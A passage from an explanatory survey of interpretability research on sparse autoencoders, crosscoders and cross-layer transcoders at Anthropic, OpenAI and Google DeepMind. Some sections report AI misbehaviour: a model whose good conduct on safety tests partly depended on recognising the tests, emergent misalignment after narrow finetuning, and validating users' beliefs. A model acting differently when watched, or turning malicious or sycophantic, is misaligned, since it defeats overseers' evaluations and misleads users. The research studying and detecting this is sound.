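A crosscoder can also compare two models. Lindsey and colleagues trained one with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model Anthropic had finetuned it from. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents of its own, and the two shared the other 99%. This suggests that finetuning added relatively few features, though a dictionary of this size would miss rare ones. The researchers could not readily interpret most of the latents specific to one model. In a follow-up, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*,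 Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that such latents tend to fire often and in unrelated contexts.

Knowing which features are present still does not explain how the model computes one from another. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, addressed this with the *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the output of the MLP blocks at that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of the block at layer $\ell$ is

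$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ contains the latents that read from layer $\ell'$. To trace an answer, researchers hold the model's attention patterns and normalisation fixed for one prompt. The direct effect of one latent on another is then its strength multiplied by a fixed weight. If a latent for Kobe Bryant had a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards a latent for the Lakers, it would contribute 2 to that latent's input. An attribution graph shows these contributions from the prompt to the answer. It therefore includes the intermediate steps that the Sonnet SAEs lacked.

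Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The largest Haiku transcoder had slightly fewer latents across all layers than the largest Sonnet SAE had for one layer. The Haiku transcoders' training text included finetuning data, unlike that of the Sonnet SAEs.

Ameisen and colleagues justified the extra compute mainly by comparing the cross-layer transcoder with separate transcoders for each layer. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer version and 3.7 with separate transcoders. The separate transcoders produced a chain of seven steps, all latents for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version reduced to latents in the first layer. Shorter paths are easier to read, but if the model does strengthen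 its representation of Copenhagen step by step, the shorter graph leaves out part of the computation.

The graphs also have larger gaps. They show what information moves between tokens but not why the model's attention moves it. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model chose B because a latent had marked B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. On a garbled request for malware, the graph showed almost nothing but reconstruction error for the garbled words.

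Some problems from 2024 also recurred. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a latent active on all of them. They found none, and latents became more specific as the dictionary grew. To make graphs readable, they grouped related latents by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

Despite these gaps, the method produced explanations that a probe could not easily have provided. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Haiku in nine case studies in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one, they found latents that lead the model to respond that it cannot answer, and others that suppress them when the question is about someone familiar to the model. This suggests that the model may invent an answer when a name is familiar but it has little information about the person.

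Anthropic has also used single-layer SAEs in safety tests before releasing a model. For the 2025 system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, its researchers looked for latents whose activity on tests of misbehaviour had increased during finetuning. Many of these latents concerned artificial or suspicious situations. Suppressing some such representations made the model misbehave more often, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

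Anthropic knew about the unfavourable comparisons. Ameisen and colleagues listed poor results in classification and steering among the known limitations of SAEs. But they did not base their decision on these results, because they wanted to explain computations, which a probe that detects a concept does not do. In the abstract it added to the Sonnet paper in May 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it still had no full answer to the validation problem.

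### OpenAI's search for the causes of misbehaviour

OpenAI continued its interpretability research after disbanding the Superalignment team. It used SAEs to study *emergent misalignment*, in which finetuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave maliciously on unrelated prompts. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues compared SAE latents in GPT-4o before and after such finetuning. They selected the latents whose activity had changed most, steered the model with each one and had a language model grade the answers.

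One latent, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Steering with it could increase or reduce the misbehaviour. Nobody had to guess beforehand that a persona was involved, so this is the kind of discovery Anthropic had hoped SAEs would allow.

OpenAI said it wanted to look inside the model because, although current reasoning models often write down reasoning that helps explain their behaviour, future ones might not, and other models do not write out their reasoning. Its explanation did not cite a test in which SAEs beat a simpler method.

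In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, pointed out a weakness in the method. The latents that change most during finetuning do not necessarily cause the misbehaviour. Steering with every latent would avoid this problem, but it would take too much compute for an SAE with 2 million latents, the size they typically used. They instead estimated how much each latent's direction contributed to an answer:

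$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's direction, $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the model's loss on that answer. Suppose the loss falls by 0.5 for every unit the activation moves along $d_i$, and the activation is 3 units above average in that direction. Then $\delta$ is 1.5, which is the estimated increase in loss if the activation returned to average along $d_i$. One gradient is enough to calculate $\delta$ for every latent, but the estimate is poor if the gradient changes much over those 3 units.

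Dupre la Tour and Mossing then looked for latents that contributed more to bad answers than to good answers to the same prompt. They used 35 pairs of answers from a model finetuned on inaccurate health information and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validates users' beliefs when it should not. In both cases, they found more latents that could steer the behaviour among the 100 chosen this way than among the 100 whose activity differed most between a misaligned and a normal model.

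The same latent, which fires on emotionally charged political writing, came first in both cases. Steering a normal model with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a latent with the opposite effect. It fires on instructional and explanatory text, and its activity fell more than any other latent's in misaligned models. Steering with it reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model tested, and the answers stayed coherent.

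These results show that some latents have large and useful effects, but they don't show that OpenAI needed an SAE to produce those effects. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared two ways of choosing latents and included random latents as a control. They did not compare the chosen latents with a direction calculated from the good and bad answers. In AxBench, that kind of direction steered better than SAE latents.

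Their formula also leaves out the SAE's encoder, so the SAE serves only as a list of directions worth testing. This avoids some of the problems found in 2024. For example, a latent that fails to fire because a more specific latent has absorbed its feature can still have a useful direction.

Some OpenAI researchers also tried to make SAEs unnecessary. In November 2025, Leo Gao, who had led the work on the GPT-4 SAE, and several colleagues published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. For simple tasks, they could isolate circuits small enough for a person to follow. Anthropic had taken a different approach in 2023, trying to prevent polysemantic neurons by limiting how many neurons could fire at once.

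The sparse models were less capable than ordinary models of the same size, and the researchers could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The method is therefore far from replacing SAEs on a production model. Early experiments suggested, however, that a sparse model might help explain an existing dense one.

### Google DeepMind's decision to deprioritise SAEs

In April 2024, the two main goals of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on them. Less than a year later, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team was giving basic SAE research a lower priority.

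The team had decided to judge SAEs by whether they helped with a practical task. It reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with something as hard as detecting deception, they should already make some easier task possible. The team tested them on detecting harmful prompts because it thought SAEs might have an advantage there, but ordinary probes did better on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

Smith and colleagues called this result disheartening but said it would not have changed their plans on its own. They also cited negative results from other groups, including the probing study *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the AxBench results on steering, and a study of removing knowledge from models. The lack of positive results concerned them most. They argued that any one task might be a poor fit for SAEs, but if SAEs were a major advance, researchers should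 not have had so much trouble finding realistic tasks on which SAEs beat simpler methods.

The team did not call SAEs useless or rule out returning to them, and it said it was hard to tell permanent flaws from fixable ones. The SAE could have been working properly in the failed test if harmful intent was not a single concept in the model and the probe combined many concepts. SAE latents had also exposed misleading formatting differences in the team's data. The team removed those differences before the comparison, which may have helped the ordinary probes too.

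Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating unexplained behaviour, citing the auditing game as an example. They recommended that other researchers spend less effort on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity and more on understanding why SAEs fail at practical tasks. They also suggested looking for ways to train SAEs with much less compute, even at some loss of quality. The team planned to compare models, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length.

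DeepMind was also pessimistic about transcoders and crosscoders, which it did not expect to transform interpretability soon, if ever. Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* the same month. The two labs disagreed mainly about what a dictionary has to do to be worth using. A probe is a fair alternative for detecting harmful prompts, but it cannot trace a computation, so DeepMind's experiment is little evidence about Anthropic's new use of dictionaries. DeepMind's broader argument still applies to that use, because Anthropic had shown that one kind of dictionary produces clearer graphs than another, but not that these graphs help people find or fix problems they would otherwise miss.

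### Why DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a new set of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* explains that the team had given basic research on SAEs a lower priority but still hoped they would be a useful tool for others. The technical paper describes the release as a response to a surge of research that used SAEs to study how models carry out complex tasks. It does not cite a new test in which SAEs beat probes, and its list of open problems still includes finding tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines.

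The two decisions are compatible. A lab can doubt that better SAE designs will transform the field and still think that hundreds of outside researchers will benefit from finished dictionaries, which take little compute to use.

The release covers every layer of all five Gemma 3 sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. The first Gemma Scope covered only three layers of its 27-billion-parameter model. Google DeepMind also included transcoders for every layer, crosscoders that span four layers, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models. It said it stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first release, and trained more than a trillion parameters.

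Several changes respond to known flaws. DeepMind adopted the Matryoshka design and added a penalty that eliminated latents firing on more than 10% of tokens. For the chat models, it trained on the models' own answers to real user prompts, which it had not done for the first release. This last change came partly from the project that had led the team to deprioritise SAEs, in which Smith and colleagues found that briefly training an existing SAE on chat data worked about as well as training a new one from scratch.

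### What the labs reused from 2024

A dictionary works only for the model a lab trained it on, or a closely related one. Anthropic therefore had to train new dictionaries when it moved from Sonnet to Haiku, as did OpenAI when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The training methods and code stayed useful for longer than the dictionaries did.

DeepMind documented its reuse of earlier code and methods most clearly. Callum McDougall led most of the work on Gemma Scope 2, using an adapted version of the code that Tom Lieberum, Vikrant Varma and others had written for the original SAEs. For single-layer dictionaries, the team also kept its earlier methods for shuffling data and splitting SAEs across processors.

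Multi-layer dictionaries needed more changes because each latent writes to many layers, and the compute for a simple implementation grows with the square of the number of layers. DeepMind reduced this to roughly linear growth with a version of the sparse kernels that Gao had written for OpenAI's SAEs. It also started multi-layer training from finished single-layer dictionaries. When it simply joined these dictionaries, many latents from different layers represented the same concept, so it developed a way to skip latents that closely matched one already chosen.

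Anthropic likewise kept its basic system of storing activations on disk and dividing latents among processors. Templeton and Conerly, the core contributors to the Sonnet paper, also co-wrote *Circuit Tracing*. But the new design, the cross-layer transcoder, moved the bottleneck to the network. For the same computation per processor, it multiplies the data sent over the network by the number of layers in the model. Ameisen and colleagues had not yet adopted OpenAI's sparse kernels, though they expected the kernels to help cross-layer transcoders even more than ordinary ones.

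Training still required a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B, trained on 3 billion tokens, would take $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. That is about a ninth of the compute used for the whole first Gemma Scope, and about 150 times the compute used for one of its SAEs with 131,072 latents for the same model.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a library for generating attribution graphs on popular open models, with an interactive viewer on Neuronpedia. Outside researchers could then test the method on models whose weights they had, even if they could not train such dictionaries themselves.
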